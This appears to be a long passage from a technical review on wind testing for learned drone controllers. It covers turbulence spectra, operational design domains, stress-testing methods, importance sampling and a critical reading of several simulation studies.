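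Continuous turbulence contains fluctuations of many sizes at once, and a spectrum describes how the variance σ² divides among them. Two models are standard. For fluctuations along the wind, they are:

Dryden: Φ_u(Ω) = σ_u² · (2L_u / π) / (1 + (L_u·Ω)²)

von Kármán: Φ_u(Ω) = σ_u² · (2L_u / π) / (1 + (1.339·L_u·Ω)²)^(5/6)

Ω is the spatial frequency in radians per metre, equal to 2π divided by the wavelength of a fluctuation. Φ_u(Ω) is the variance per unit of spatial frequency, σ_u is the standard deviation of the speed along the wind, and L_u is the length scale, roughly the size of the eddies that carry most of the energy. Vertical fluctuations have their own standard deviation σ_w, length scale L_w and spectrum Φ_w:

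Dryden: Φ_w(Ω) = σ_w² · (L_w / π) · (1 + 3(L_w·Ω)²) / (1 + (L_w·Ω)²)²

von Kármán: Φ_w(Ω) = σ_w² · (L_w / π) · (1 + (8/3)(1.339·L_w·Ω)²) / (1 + (1.339·L_w·Ω)²)^(11/6)

The Dryden model is easier to simulate because simple filters can produce its turbulence from random noise. The von Kármán model has the physically correct fall-off in energy at small scales, where the Dryden model has too little energy. With a length scale of 10 metres, the von Kármán spectrum has about 2.4 times as much energy along the wind as the Dryden spectrum at a wavelength of 1 metre.

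The length scale matters more than the choice between the two models. For a drone hovering in an 8 m/s wind with Dryden turbulence and a length scale of 10 metres, about 8 per cent of the variance along the wind comes from fluctuations above 1 Hz. At 50 metres, the share is below 2 per cent. Flying upwind at a ground speed of 10 m/s raises the 10-metre figure to 18 per cent, because the drone passes through the same eddies faster. An adapting controller struggles to follow fast fluctuations, so two winds with the same mean and turbulence intensity can be very different tests if their length scales differ.

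Developers often fix the length scale for convenience, although it changes with height in real air. Huang kept it at 10 metres in the statistical wind. In the detailed simulation, the correlation time and mean speed at a height of 1.2 metres imply a length scale of about 18 metres.

### Coherent structures and large-eddy simulation

The Dryden and von Kármán models both assume that the wind's statistics stay constant over time and that its speeds follow a bell curve. They also leave out coherent structures, because a spectrum gives the energy at each scale but not how the fluctuations are arranged. For example, a vortex from the corner of a building has rising air on one side and sinking air on the other, a pattern that a random sum of waves with the same spectrum will rarely produce.

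Coherent structures can also make extreme gusts more common without changing the usual summary figures. For one set of test winds, Huang added vortices and gust fronts to random turbulence and scaled them to keep the turbulence intensity the same. More of the variation then came from rare, large events. If wind speed follows a normal distribution, it is more than three standard deviations above its mean for less than a second in every ten minutes, but strong structures can make that time longer.

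Large-eddy simulation produces such structures by solving the equations of air motion for eddies larger than the grid cells and approximating the effect of smaller ones. In Huang's simulation of air over flat ground, long streaks of fast and slow air formed without being specified, as did bursts of air towards and away from the ground.

Huang's large-eddy simulation used grid cells 0.78 metres wide, more than three times the width of the racing drone, so it could not resolve the small eddies that twist a drone. Huang saved the wind every half second, which is too seldom to capture fluctuations faster than once a second at a fixed point. The terrain had no buildings, and Huang obtained other wind speeds by rescaling a single record. A statement that a controller was trained in large-eddy simulation is therefore incomplete without the grid size, the time step and the terrain.

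### The operational design domain

Aviation engineers have long written down the conditions in which an aircraft must work, called its operational domain. According to Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), operational requirements contain the parameters and values that define this domain. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term for the whole system and adds an operational design domain for the learned part. The design domain needs finer detail because developers use it to select training data and to monitor the inputs in flight. A limit such as "wind up to 12 m/s" may be enough for a pilot, but a developer needs more detail to decide what to simulate.

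The car industry uses "operational design domain" for the whole vehicle, so readers need to check which meaning applies in a report. The draft EASA (2026) released for comment in June extends the guidance to reinforcement learning. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants to state the boundaries of the operational domain and what the system should not be used for.

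EASA does not prescribe a method for getting from one domain to the other, but Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose one in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). They first describe the users, their tasks and the situations in which they will use the system. From this they build a table that gives each operating condition a value and unit and marks whether the domain includes or excludes it. They then break the system into functions and identify which are learned.

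For each learned part, the developers keep the conditions relevant to its function and convert them to the quantities it receives. They add sensor effects and any further conditions identified by experts or found in existing datasets. The new table has two extra columns, for each quantity's statistical distribution and its source. Experts then check the result.

Werner and colleagues apply the method to a system that warns pilots of collisions. The whole system works at altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, but the network that gives climb and descend advice needs only the difference in altitude between two aircraft. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network looks up to one minute ahead, so its design domain covers differences of up to 10,000 feet either way.

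For a drone, the corresponding conversion is from forecast wind to wind at the aircraft. Many policies receive neither as an input, so the design domain also needs to include the lean angles, speeds and tracking errors that the wind produces. The distribution column matters too, because a policy trained mostly below 5 m/s has had much less training in strong wind than one trained evenly from 0 to 12 m/s, even though both have the same limits.

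An aircraft with several learned parts needs a design domain for each part. Tasim and Sun trained their wind estimator on turbulence intensities of 8 to 25 per cent and their policy on 5 to 25 per cent. Their tests at 5 per cent were therefore within the policy's range but below the estimator's. A design domain may be wider than the operational domain, because training on a broader range can make a model more stable.

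The DLR table lists the range of each condition separately, so it cannot express limits that depend on one another. For example, Tasim and Sun limit the reference wind according to the shear exponent, so some combinations within their listed ranges may never occur in training. To find such gaps, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, divide each variable into intervals, form every combination, remove those that are impossible or irrelevant to safety, and list any remaining ones that contain no data. In their collision-avoidance example, the removals cut the number of combinations by about 60 per cent.

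Dividing wind speed into four intervals, turbulence intensity into three, height into three and load into two gives 72 combinations to check for a drone. Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered once it contains one data point. This check can reveal missing training data, but they acknowledge that covering a combination does not guarantee correct behaviour in it.

### Both ranges in one table

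The table below gives an example for an imaginary inspection drone. Its policy was trained in a simulator that sets the wind directly at the drone, and operators may fly it at heights of up to 80 metres in a forecast wind of up to 10 m/s. The power law with an exponent of 1/7 converts between the forecast wind and the wind at the drone.

Under the 10 m/s forecast limit, the mean wind at 80 metres can reach 13.5 m/s, which is above the 12 m/s maximum used to train the policy. Operators could bring the mean wind back within the training range by lowering the forecast limit to 8.9 m/s or the height limit to about 36 metres. The policy would still meet vertical wind and vortices that were absent from training.

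| Variable | Training range | Operating range | Outside training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | Not modelled | 2–80 m | Affects the wind values below |
| Mean wind at 10 m, for flight at 80 m | 0–8.9 m/s (converted) | 0–10 m/s (ten-minute average) | 8.9–10 m/s |
| Mean wind at the drone | 0–12 m/s | 0–13.5 m/s | 12–13.5 m/s |
| Distribution of mean wind | Even across the range | Mostly 3–8 m/s | Nothing further |
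| Turbulence intensity at the drone | 5–15% | 10% at 80 m, rising to 25% at 2 m | 15–25%, near the ground |
| Mean wind plus three standard deviations | Up to 17.4 m/s | Up to 17.5 m/s | Almost nothing |
| Speed over the ground | 0–5 m/s | 0–8 m/s | 5–8 m/s |
| Relative wind when flying upwind in that peak | Up to 22.4 m/s | Up to 25.5 m/s | 22.4–25.5 m/s |
| Turbulence length scale | 10 m only | 2–50 m | Every length except 10 m |
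| 1-cosine gusts | Up to 5 m/s, 10–50 m long | Up to 4 m/s, 2–50 m long | Gusts shorter than 10 m |
| Vertical wind | None | Up to 3 m/s up or down, beside structures | All vertical wind |
| Coherent structures | None | Vortices from bridge edges and masts | All coherent structures |

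## Choosing the test winds

Comparing the training and operating ranges shows which winds a controller may encounter without having been trained in them. The tester then has to choose winds that cover those gaps, in an order that makes each failure easy to interpret. For example, a crash in an unfamiliar wind is weak evidence that the wind was the cause if the same drone also crashes in still air.

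### Deciding what counts as a failure

Before the first flight, the tester should write down what counts as a failure, how long each flight will last, how many flights to make in each wind and when to stop the series. Someone who sets these rules after seeing the results can easily pick a limit that the drone happened to meet.

Researchers use very different limits to decide when a flight has failed. Huang ended a flight if the drone touched the ground, leaned more than 60 degrees or left a set volume of air. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control*, count a flight as failed if the drone is ever more than 5 metres from its commanded position. Their controllers' errors averaged 3 to 7 centimetres in undisturbed air, so a drone could stray more than 50 times that far and still pass. The limit should be based on the task, because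 a drone inspecting a bridge from 2 metres away may hit it before its error reaches 5 metres.

The failure boundary, the wind at which failures become too frequent, also depends on the failure rate chosen to define it. Huang looks for the winds at which 20 and 50 per cent of flights crash. Zhang and colleagues suggest raising the disturbance until the success rate falls to a threshold such as 10 per cent. A boundary set at a 90 per cent failure rate can help to rank controllers, but an operating limit needs a much lower rate.

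Flight length affects the average error. In Huang's tests, the simulator ended the geometric controller's calm flights as soon as the drone came within a tenth of a millimetre of its target. Those short flights consisted mostly of the climb to the hover point, so the average error was 0.29 m in calm air but 0.14 to 0.16 m in wind. A reader who didn't know the stopping rule might conclude that wind made the controller more accurate.

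### From calm air to the failure boundary

The table below shows the full test sequence for the imaginary inspection drone described earlier, whose policy was trained in mean winds of up to 12 m/s. All speeds are mean wind speeds at the drone.

| Stage | Test winds | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Calm air | No wind | A fault unrelated to wind |
| New winds inside the training range | 3, 6 and 9 m/s | A policy fitted too closely to its practice winds |
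| Edge of the training range | 12 m/s with 15% turbulence intensity | Too little practice in strong wind |
| Beyond the training range | 13 m/s, 14 m/s and so on, up to the failure boundary | Unfamiliar inputs or too little thrust |
| Same mean wind, different structure | 9 m/s with 2-metre or 50-metre eddies, then with vortices and vertical gusts | Dependence on one kind of wind |
| Combinations | 9 and 12 m/s from several directions, with a payload, a low battery and faster flight | Factors that are harmless alone but not together |

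Calm-air flights give the tester a baseline error and failure rate for measuring the effect of wind. They also expose policies that are unreliable in all conditions. Huang trained a group of policies in each of five wind conditions, and four of the groups had at least one crash in calm air.

The next test winds have familiar speeds and turbulence but new sequences of gusts. A policy that does well in its practice winds and badly in these has overfitted to particular recordings. Keeping the training and test data separate takes some care. *WAND* trained a wind estimator on short stretches of flight data, and divided complete flights between training and testing before cutting them into stretches. Dividing the stretches instead would have put nearly identical neighbours in both sets. Huang used the same ten-minute wind record from a large-eddy simulation for both training and testing, with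 a new random starting point for each flight. Good results in that record are therefore weak evidence of how a policy would perform in new wind, even wind of the same kind.

The tester combines the strongest mean wind with the highest turbulence intensity used in training, because an average over the whole training range can hide a weakness at its edge. In Tasim and Sun's *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, the learned controller's tracking error was 48 per cent lower than a PD controller's across mean winds of 4 to 12 m/s. Sensing the wind accounted for little of that improvement in light winds but roughly half of it in strong winds. A faulty wind estimate would therefore do most of its harm near the edge, and averaging in the results from lighter winds would understate it.

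Beyond the edge, the tester raises the wind in steps until the failure rate passes the chosen threshold. The steps should be small because drag grows with the square of the wind speed. Going from 12 to 13 m/s raises the drag by 17 per cent, while going to 16 m/s raises it by 78 per cent. Huang tested at 0, 4, 8 and 12 m/s and reports that the PID controller's crash rate passed 50 per cent at 2 m/s. That figure is only the midpoint between 0 m/s, where no flight crashed, and 4 m/s, where every flight did. After the first failures, the tester should go back and test speeds between the last good step and the first bad one.

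Each step should also use a fixed disturbance. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the simulator raises the maximum payload from zero to twice the drone's weight and draws a random payload up to that maximum for each flight. The step labelled 200 per cent therefore includes flights with light loads, so its success rate can be higher than it would be at the full load.

A series may also end without any failures. Zhang and colleagues raised the gusts on a 0.75 kg drone from 0 to 5 m/s in steps of 1 m/s, and all three controllers completed every flight, although their errors grew. The boundary therefore lies above 5 m/s. Testing should also continue past the operating limit. The inspection drone's limit is 13.5 m/s, and stopping there would leave it unknown whether failures begin at 14 or 20 m/s.

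### Changing the structure, then combining factors

Once the boundary is known, the tester returns to a wind that the drone handles well and changes the wind's structure but not its mean speed. A moderate wind leaves thrust in reserve, so a new failure is more likely to come from the structure than from a lack of power. Changing one property at a time, such as eddy size, makes the cause easier to find.

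The measured penalty for an unfamiliar wind depends on which familiar wind is used as the baseline. *WAND* trained its estimator on constant, turbulent and gusty winds, then tested it on a mixture that was not in the training data. The estimator's error was 0.197 m/s² in the mixture, compared with 0.188 m/s² in ordinary turbulence and 0.078 m/s² in constant wind. Most of the increase over constant wind came from the difficulty of fluctuating wind, and the new mixture added very little.

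Wind direction is the simplest factor to add and can be easy to overlook. In another *WAND* experiment, a drone flew past a fixed set of obstacles in a 7.5 m/s crosswind. One controller cancelled the estimated wind force but did not use the estimate to choose its route. It succeeded in 12 of 20 flights with the wind from one side and in none of 20 with the wind reversed. The full WAND system, which also used the estimate to plan its route, succeeded in every flight in both directions. Testing in only one wind direction could have made the weaker controller look usable.

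Vertical wind also needs its own test flights. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CrazyFlie 2.X Quadrotor* (2023), a horizontal push helped a simulated drone reach its hover point sooner and raised its reward, while a strong upward push sharply reduced the reward. Averaging the rewards over all wind directions would have partly cancelled these opposite effects.

A compact payload makes a quadrotor lean less in wind but leaves it less thrust for gusts. The 2.59 kg quadrotor discussed earlier leans about 20 degrees to hold its position in a 20 m/s wind. With a compact 1 kg load it would lean only about 15 degrees, because the same drag acts on a heavier aircraft, but hovering in that wind would take about 57 per cent of its maximum thrust instead of 43 per cent. A bulky load would also add drag, and an off-centre load would need more thrust from the motors on one side.

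A low battery reduces the rotors' top speed. Thrust grows with the square of rotor speed, so a 10 per cent loss of top speed removes 19 per cent of the maximum thrust. Zhang and colleagues represent battery depletion, along with wear and hardware differences, by multiplying each rotor's thrust by its own random factor. In one of their examples, the factors range from 0.71 to 1.28. Separate factors are a good test of mismatched motors, but a low battery weakens all four together, so testing for it requires lowering the top speed of every rotor at once.

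New manoeuvres come last, including faster upwind legs, sharp turns and changes of flight mode. The timing of a mode change can matter as much as the wind. A drone may handle a gust and a return-to-home command separately but lose control when the command arrives halfway through the gust. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) presents SaFUZZ, a tool that varies timing and environmental conditions to find such failures in small drones.

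Each added factor multiplies the number of combinations to test. Two wind directions, two payloads, two battery levels and two manoeuvres give 16 combinations, each of which needs many flights. A tester who cannot fly all 16 can still cover every pair of settings with five combinations. For example, one combination can have all four factors at their easier settings, and each of the other four can have three factors at their harder settings and a different factor at its easier one. This could still miss failures that need all four harder settings at once, so the tester should also fly the worst credible combination.

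### Replaying the same wind for every controller

If two controllers fly in different random winds, one may do better because it met weaker gusts. Testers can remove this difference by replaying the same wind for each controller. They record or generate the wind once, as a function of place and time, and start every controller at the same point and moment in it. In a simulator, storing the random seed that generated the wind is enough to reproduce it. Controllers that adapt in flight must also start each replay with the same internal state, or they may carry over what they learned from the previous flight.

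*Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026) tests three controllers on a simulated fixed-wing drone in the same 20 scenarios, each with a specified steady wind and gust. The paper describes the results as paired comparisons and warns against reading them as independent flights. The 60 flights cover only 20 scenarios, and adding another might reverse the controllers' ranking.

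Replaying a wind shows clearly how different controllers respond to the same event. In one of Huang's shared winds, two vortices passed on either side of the hover point. The geometric controller kept the racing drone within about 1 cm of its target. Under a policy trained on gusts, the drone swung slowly within about 30 cm of it.

A drone may encounter different wind in each replay, even though the wind field is the same. A drone that has drifted 5 metres can miss a vortex that hits a better-controlled one, so the tester should record the wind at the drone on every flight. If the recording comes from a single mast, however, the simulator has to apply the same wind everywhere at once, so the drone never flies from sheltered air into a strong flow.

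Even a long recording contains a limited sample of wind. Huang's 600-second record has about 165 independent samples of turbulence at hover height, so hundreds of flights starting at random points in it will encounter many of the same gusts. More flights would improve the estimate of a controller's performance in that record, but estimating its performance in other winds requires more records.

### Searching for damaging winds

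A hand-written list contains only the winds the tester thought of. If the wind can take five speeds and changes every half second, a 30-second flight has about 10⁴² possible sequences. Automated search uses simulated flights to look for damaging sequences.

An early tool was DroneReqValidator, which Agrawal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles*. It uses fuzzing, a software-testing method that runs many altered copies of a test. The user sets the pass conditions and the maximum wind, and the platform raises the wind exponentially from one copy to the next. Monitoring software checks the conditions throughout the flight, so nobody has to judge the result by watching. In a simulated beach rescue, the drone passed at 23 mph (10.3 m/s), but at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) the wind blew it into the lake.

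The boundary could lie anywhere in the gap of about 3 m/s between these two results. The fuzzing is closer to an automated stepped test than to a full search, because it follows a preset pattern and does not use one flight's result to choose the next wind.

*DroneWiS* (Zhang and Agrawal, 2024) added more realistic wind to the same platform. The software divides a three-dimensional model of a real place into one-metre cells, marks those that contain buildings or terrain, and computes how air flows through the rest. Zhang and Agrawal used it to recreate a 2022 accident in which a drone took off between two buildings. The simulated drone climbed easily between the sheltering walls, then flew chaotically when it met the strong wind at roof height. In AirSim's uniform wind, it followed a smooth curve from takeoff.

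The comparison shows that testing in a uniform wind can miss a serious hazard. It does not establish that the computed flow matches the real one, because Zhang and Agrawal had no wind measurements to compare it with. DroneWiS also produces test winds without searching through them, so the tester has to choose the place, wind speed and direction.

Newer tools use results to decide what to test next. *AutonomyLens* (2026), from researchers who worked on the earlier platform, proposes generating follow-up scenarios after a failure, such as stronger gusts or an earlier loss of satellite positioning. It also warns that language models used to explain failures may oversimplify those with several causes.

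Adaptive stress testing trains a second policy, the adversary, to cause failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and Saksena, 2018) applied it to an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop in which the adversary chooses a disturbance, the simulator applies it, and the system under test responds. The simulator then returns the disturbance's likelihood and whether a failure has occurred. The adversary's reward depends on both, so it learns to cause failures with disturbances that are as likely as possible. The adversary doesn't need access to the controller's internals.

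The likelihood term can favour several moderate gusts over one extreme gust. If the gusts are independent and their sizes follow a bell curve, a sequence with one gust of four standard deviations and two of zero is about one-seventh as likely as three gusts of two standard deviations each. If the three smaller gusts arrive in time with the drone's own swaying and make it crash too, the search will rank them above the single large gust. A test that only raises the peak gust would not find this failure.

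Lee, Mengshoel and Saksena also describe a differential version, which looks for failures in one system that do not occur in another. A drone developer could use it to find winds that a new policy cannot handle but its predecessor can.

The most recent work comes from shipping. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (November 2026), Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues train an adversary to steer several simulated ships towards collisions with the one under test. The adversary has a memory because it sees only part of the simulation at any moment. Its reward discourages abrupt changes of course, which would make the encounters unrealistic. The adversary remained effective when the team switched to another version of the collision-avoidance software, so a developer may not need to train a new one for every update.

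A search for adverse winds needs limits on the winds it can choose, or it will find impossible ones. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025), the adversary changes the aircraft's aerodynamics instead of the wind, and the limits on the size and speed of its changes come from flight data. In *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing* (2026), the adversary steers a smoothed mean wind, and the simulator adds random turbulence that the adversary cannot control.

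Both of these studies use the adversary to train the controller. A controller trained this way has already practised against that adversary, so its test needs a different search. Similarly, once developers retrain on a damaging wind that a tester has found, that wind is part of the training range and no longer counts as new. Before they retrain, the tester should replay the wind with a classical baseline to see whether any controller could have survived it.

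### Why a search does not give a failure rate

A search concentrates on bad winds, so the share of its flights that fail depends mainly on how good the search is. If 300 of 1,000 flights in a search crash, the crash rate in ordinary weather could still be one in ten or one in a million. Sitorus and colleagues therefore treat finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks.

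Even the probability of the most likely failure is a poor estimate of the total probability of failure, because thousands of less likely wind sequences may together contribute far more. Estimating the total requires sampling winds in proportion to how often they occur, or correcting the estimate for any difference between the sampled and actual frequencies.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes such a correction, called importance sampling. The tester draws dangerous cases more often than they occur naturally and gives each flight a weight:

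P(failure) ≈ (1/N) · Σ Iᵢ · p(wᵢ)/q(wᵢ)

Here N is the number of flights, and Iᵢ is 1 if flight *i* failed and 0 if it did not. p(wᵢ) is the natural probability of the wind wᵢ, and q(wᵢ) is its probability in the test. Suppose one flight in 1,000 naturally meets a severe gust, but the tester adds a severe gust to half the simulated flights. If 40 per cent of the flights with a severe gust crash and all other flights survive, the raw crash rate is 20 per cent and the corrected rate is 0.04 per cent.

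The corrected crash rate is only as accurate as the assumed natural probabilities. If severe gusts beside a particular building are ten times as common as assumed, the true crash rate there is also ten times as high as estimated. The estimate will also miss failures in winds that the test rarely or never samples. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* points out that neither stress testing nor probability estimation guarantees performance, since neither necessarily covers every scenario. A search that finds no failures may have been too short or used a simulator that omits the damaging feature of the wind.

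### Huang's test of five training winds

Simulating realistic wind takes a lot of computation, so developers want to know whether training in it makes a policy more robust. Huang tested this in October 2026 with five conditions: calm air, separate 1-cosine gusts, von Kármán turbulence, the same turbulence with added vortices and gust fronts, and wind from a large-eddy simulation. For each condition, Huang trained five policies that differed only in their random seed, then tested every policy in all five conditions.

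The task was to climb to 1 metre and hover there. Each policy flew ten times in each condition, giving 50 flights for every pairing of training and test wind. The table shows the crash rates for the 0.83 kg racing drone, with a mean reference wind of 8 m/s in every condition except calm air.

| Controller | Calm air | Gusts | Turbulence | Turbulence with vortices | Large-eddy simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
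| Policy trained in calm air | 6% | 6% | 8% | 6% | 10% |
| Policy trained in gusts | 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Policy trained in turbulence | 8% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 14% |
| Policy trained in turbulence with vortices | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Policy trained in large-eddy simulation | 4% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| PID with gains from the 27-gram drone | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Geometric, tuned for the racer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

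The learned policies' average errors were between 0.29 and 0.33 m in every pairing of training and test wind, and policies did not consistently do best in the wind they had trained in. Huang concludes that the realism of the training wind hardly matters for this drone, that training in simple gusts ranks first in every test, and that control authority sets the limit on robustness.

The crash rates do not support the claim about gusts. The gust-trained policies had the lowest crash rate outright only in calm air. In the gust test they tied with the policies trained in turbulence with vortices, which had no crashes in the other three winds. Over all five conditions, the gust-trained policies crashed 4 times in 250 flights, those trained with vortices twice, and those trained in large-eddy simulation 5 times. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Average error does not support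 the claim either, because the gust-trained policies were slightly less accurate than two other groups in the large-eddy simulation.

The racer was also a weak test of wind. Together, the learned policies crashed in 10 of 250 calm flights and 41 of 1,000 windy ones, about 4 per cent of each. In a separate series of turbulent winds of up to 12 m/s, the crash rate was highest at 4 m/s. Most of these crashes therefore seem to have come from policies that were unreliable in any conditions.

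The racer could produce more than four times its weight in thrust, so a wind acceleration of 0.5 m/s² barely tested it, and none of the 6,750 learned-policy flights reached the thrust limit. The simulator also gave the racer the same drag coefficient as the 27-gram drone, which may understate the wind's force on a larger airframe with larger propellers. Because no wind exerted much force, the similar results cannot show that policies with different structures would cope equally well in winds that did.

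The test winds were not fully matched either. Huang equalised their speed and turbulence at the reference height, but at hover height the large-eddy wind was slower and much more turbulent. The average errors are also an imprecise measure because they include the climb. In wind, the geometric controller hovered within about a centimetre of its target, yet its average error was at least 0.14 m.

The wind affected the 27-gram drone much more strongly, and its learned policies crashed in 36 to 58 per cent of flights in 8 m/s turbulence. Huang says the gust-trained policies ranked first here too, but the policies trained in calm air had the lowest crash rate, at 36 per cent. Those trained with vortices had the highest, at 58 per cent, although they had the fewest crashes on the racer. The ranking of training winds was therefore not consistent across the two drones.

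Huang attributes the small drone's difficulties mainly to its limited control authority. That explains why every controller failed at 12 m/s, but not the results at 8 m/s. In 8 m/s turbulence, the geometric controller crashed in only 0 to 10 per cent of flights, so the drone had enough thrust to survive this wind. Most of the learned policies' crashes there therefore came from how they flew the drone.

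The PID controller crashed on the racer because of its borrowed gains, which did not suit the aircraft. As Huang acknowledges, those crashes are not evidence that learned controllers handle wind better than classical ones. On the 27-gram drone, where the gains did suit the aircraft, PID still crashed in 60 to 90 per cent of flights in 8 m/s turbulence. Huang infers that controllers with fixed gains survive sustained turbulence less well than learned policies. But the geometric controller also has fixed gains, and it survived better than the learned policies on both drones. Its perfect record on the racer may come from fewer flights than theirs, because subtracting the learned policies' flights from the study's total of 7,290 leaves ten per test condition for each classical controller.

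One difference between the training winds, in crashes on the racer, may be real. Policies trained in gusts, vortices or large-eddy simulation crashed in 11 of 750 flights, compared with 40 of 500 for those trained in calm air or plain turbulence. Separate gusts, vortices and gust fronts may give policies useful practice that plain turbulence doesn't. But each group contained only five policies, so one or two poor training runs could have caused most of its crashes.

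The study therefore gives developers no reason to use large-eddy simulation if their aircraft has plenty of thrust, is little affected by wind and only has to hover. It doesn't establish whether the simulation is worthwhile for small drones or for flight near buildings. Testing that would require an aircraft that the wind pushes hard but that still has spare thrust, in a simulator where gusts can rotate the aircraft as well as push it. Until someone runs that experiment, testers can't infer much from a policy's training wind about how it will fly in other winds, so they have to fly it in several kinds.

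## Testing in simulators, wind tunnels and outdoors

A full test sequence needs more than one setting. A simulator can repeat a flight thousands of times in exactly the same wind, but its results depend on its models of drag, motors and delays. A fan array, a wall of small computer-controlled fans, tests a physical drone in real airflow, but only across a few metres. Outdoor air contains eddies of every size, but testers cannot repeat a gust, and they have to measure the wind beside the aircraft to know what conditions they tested.

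| | Simulator | Fan array | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wind for each controller | Exactly | Same fan commands, different small eddies | No |
| Flights up to the point of failure | Thousands | Dozens, over nets | Rarely safe |
| Large eddies | Only if the wind model includes them | No wider than the array | Yes |
| Real drag, motors and delays | No | Yes | Yes |
| Position estimates as in normal use | Modelled | Usually replaced by cameras | Yes |

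### What simulators get wrong

A policy may fail outside the simulator for reasons other than wind. In *Sim-to-real transfer for fixed-wing uncrewed aerial vehicle*, Wada, Araujo-Estrada and Windsor (2022) mounted half of a model aircraft on a wind tunnel wall so that it could only pitch up and down. A policy trained in their simplest simulator followed the commanded pitch angles well in that simulator but not in the tunnel. It held the wrong angle at 10 m/s and oscillated at 20 m/s, although both speeds were within its training range of 8 to 22 m/s. The simulator left out friction, and the team suspects that delays also contributed to the oscillation.

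Either adding the measured friction to the simulator or randomizing the aircraft's aerodynamic properties during training fixed the problem. Only the policy trained with randomization still worked after the team added weights, doubled the elevator's area or deflected an aileron. However, the wind was constant in every run, and an aircraft in free flight has no pivot to cause friction.

Delay also caused trouble in free flight. In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to control the roll and pitch of a 3.8 kg fixed-wing drone. On its first flights the drone oscillated so much that the team had to halve the policy's commands to keep it airborne. They had estimated the delay between command and response at about 10 milliseconds, but training with a delay of 100 milliseconds almost eliminated the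 oscillation. The team believes the true delay is much shorter, so the longer one may be making up for other errors in the model.

Eschmann and colleagues saw some of their quadrotors bob slowly up and down, and reproduced the motion in simulation by delaying the velocity measurement by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They attribute a large part of the gap between simulation and flight to delays in firmware and state estimation. In a simulator without these delays, a drone may therefore fly stably in wind that would make the real one oscillate.

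### Tracing a gap between simulation and flight

In *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024) flew an eight-rotor drone of about 10 kg outdoors five times, then repeated the flights in simulation. A learned policy adjusted the drone's velocity commands by up to 1 m/s, and a conventional autopilot carried out the adjusted commands. To estimate the wind velocity, the team let the drone drift horizontally while holding its height, and measured its average drift velocity. The estimates were about 1.1 m/s for a short course and 4.3 m/s for a long one.

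| | Real, short course | Simulated, short course | Real, long course | Simulated, long course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the planned line | 1.18 m | 0.49 m | 1.29 m | 0.54 m |
| Largest distance | 4.6 m | 2.0 m | 5.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Time more than 2 m from the line | 15.9% | 0% | 20.7% | 0.2% |

To find the cause, Coursey and colleagues compared how often each measurement took each value in the real and simulated flights. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. The drone's heading differed greatly because the simulated drone always faced the same way, while the real autopilot turned the drone towards each waypoint. The policy received the estimated wind force relative to the drone's body, so each turn changed this input even in a steady wind.

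The team also trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct the simulated measurements, then applied it to the real ones. A large reconstruction error indicates that the real measurements at that moment were unlike any in the simulated data. The errors were largest when the drone flew south, facing the opposite way from the simulated drone.

Heading was therefore the clearest difference, but the analysis does not prove that it doubled the tracking error. A network trained on one heading will flag any other heading, and the drone did not stray much further when flying south. The real airframe and autopilot software also differed from the simulated ones. Rerunning the simulation with the drone turning towards each waypoint would show how much of the increase in error is due to heading.

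### How fan arrays make gusts

A fan-array wind tunnel can create a gust by speeding up all its fans at once, or shear by running some faster than others. *Performance Evaluation of a Fan-Array Wind Tunnel for Advanced Aerodynamic Studies* (Panigrahi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) names free-flight drone tests as one use. The array at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) has 1,296 fans in a square 2.88 metres across, according to *Fan array wind tunnel*. It can also blow vertically, and smaller arrays at its sides can help to form vortices. In *Real Time Local Wind Inference for Robust Autonomous Navigation*, Folk (2026) used the array at NASA's Ames Research Center, which has 1,134 fans, measures about 2.7 by 1.8 metres and reaches 16 m/s.

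The usable flying space in front of a fan array is smaller than the array itself. *Aerodynamic Characterization of a Fan Array Wind Generator* (2023) reports a nearly uniform core of air that narrows downstream as unsteady layers grow around it. A drone that drifts a metre sideways may leave the core and escape the wind that pushed it. A tester who checks only whether the drone recovered could then credit the controller for a recovery that happened because the drone left the wind.

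The array's width also limits the size of the eddies it can produce. In an 8 m/s wind, a 50-metre gust takes about 6 seconds to pass, and the fans can imitate it by speeding up and slowing down over that time. But the gust will be only as wide as the array, so an array a few metres across cannot reproduce a 50-metre eddy that carries a drone sideways for several seconds.

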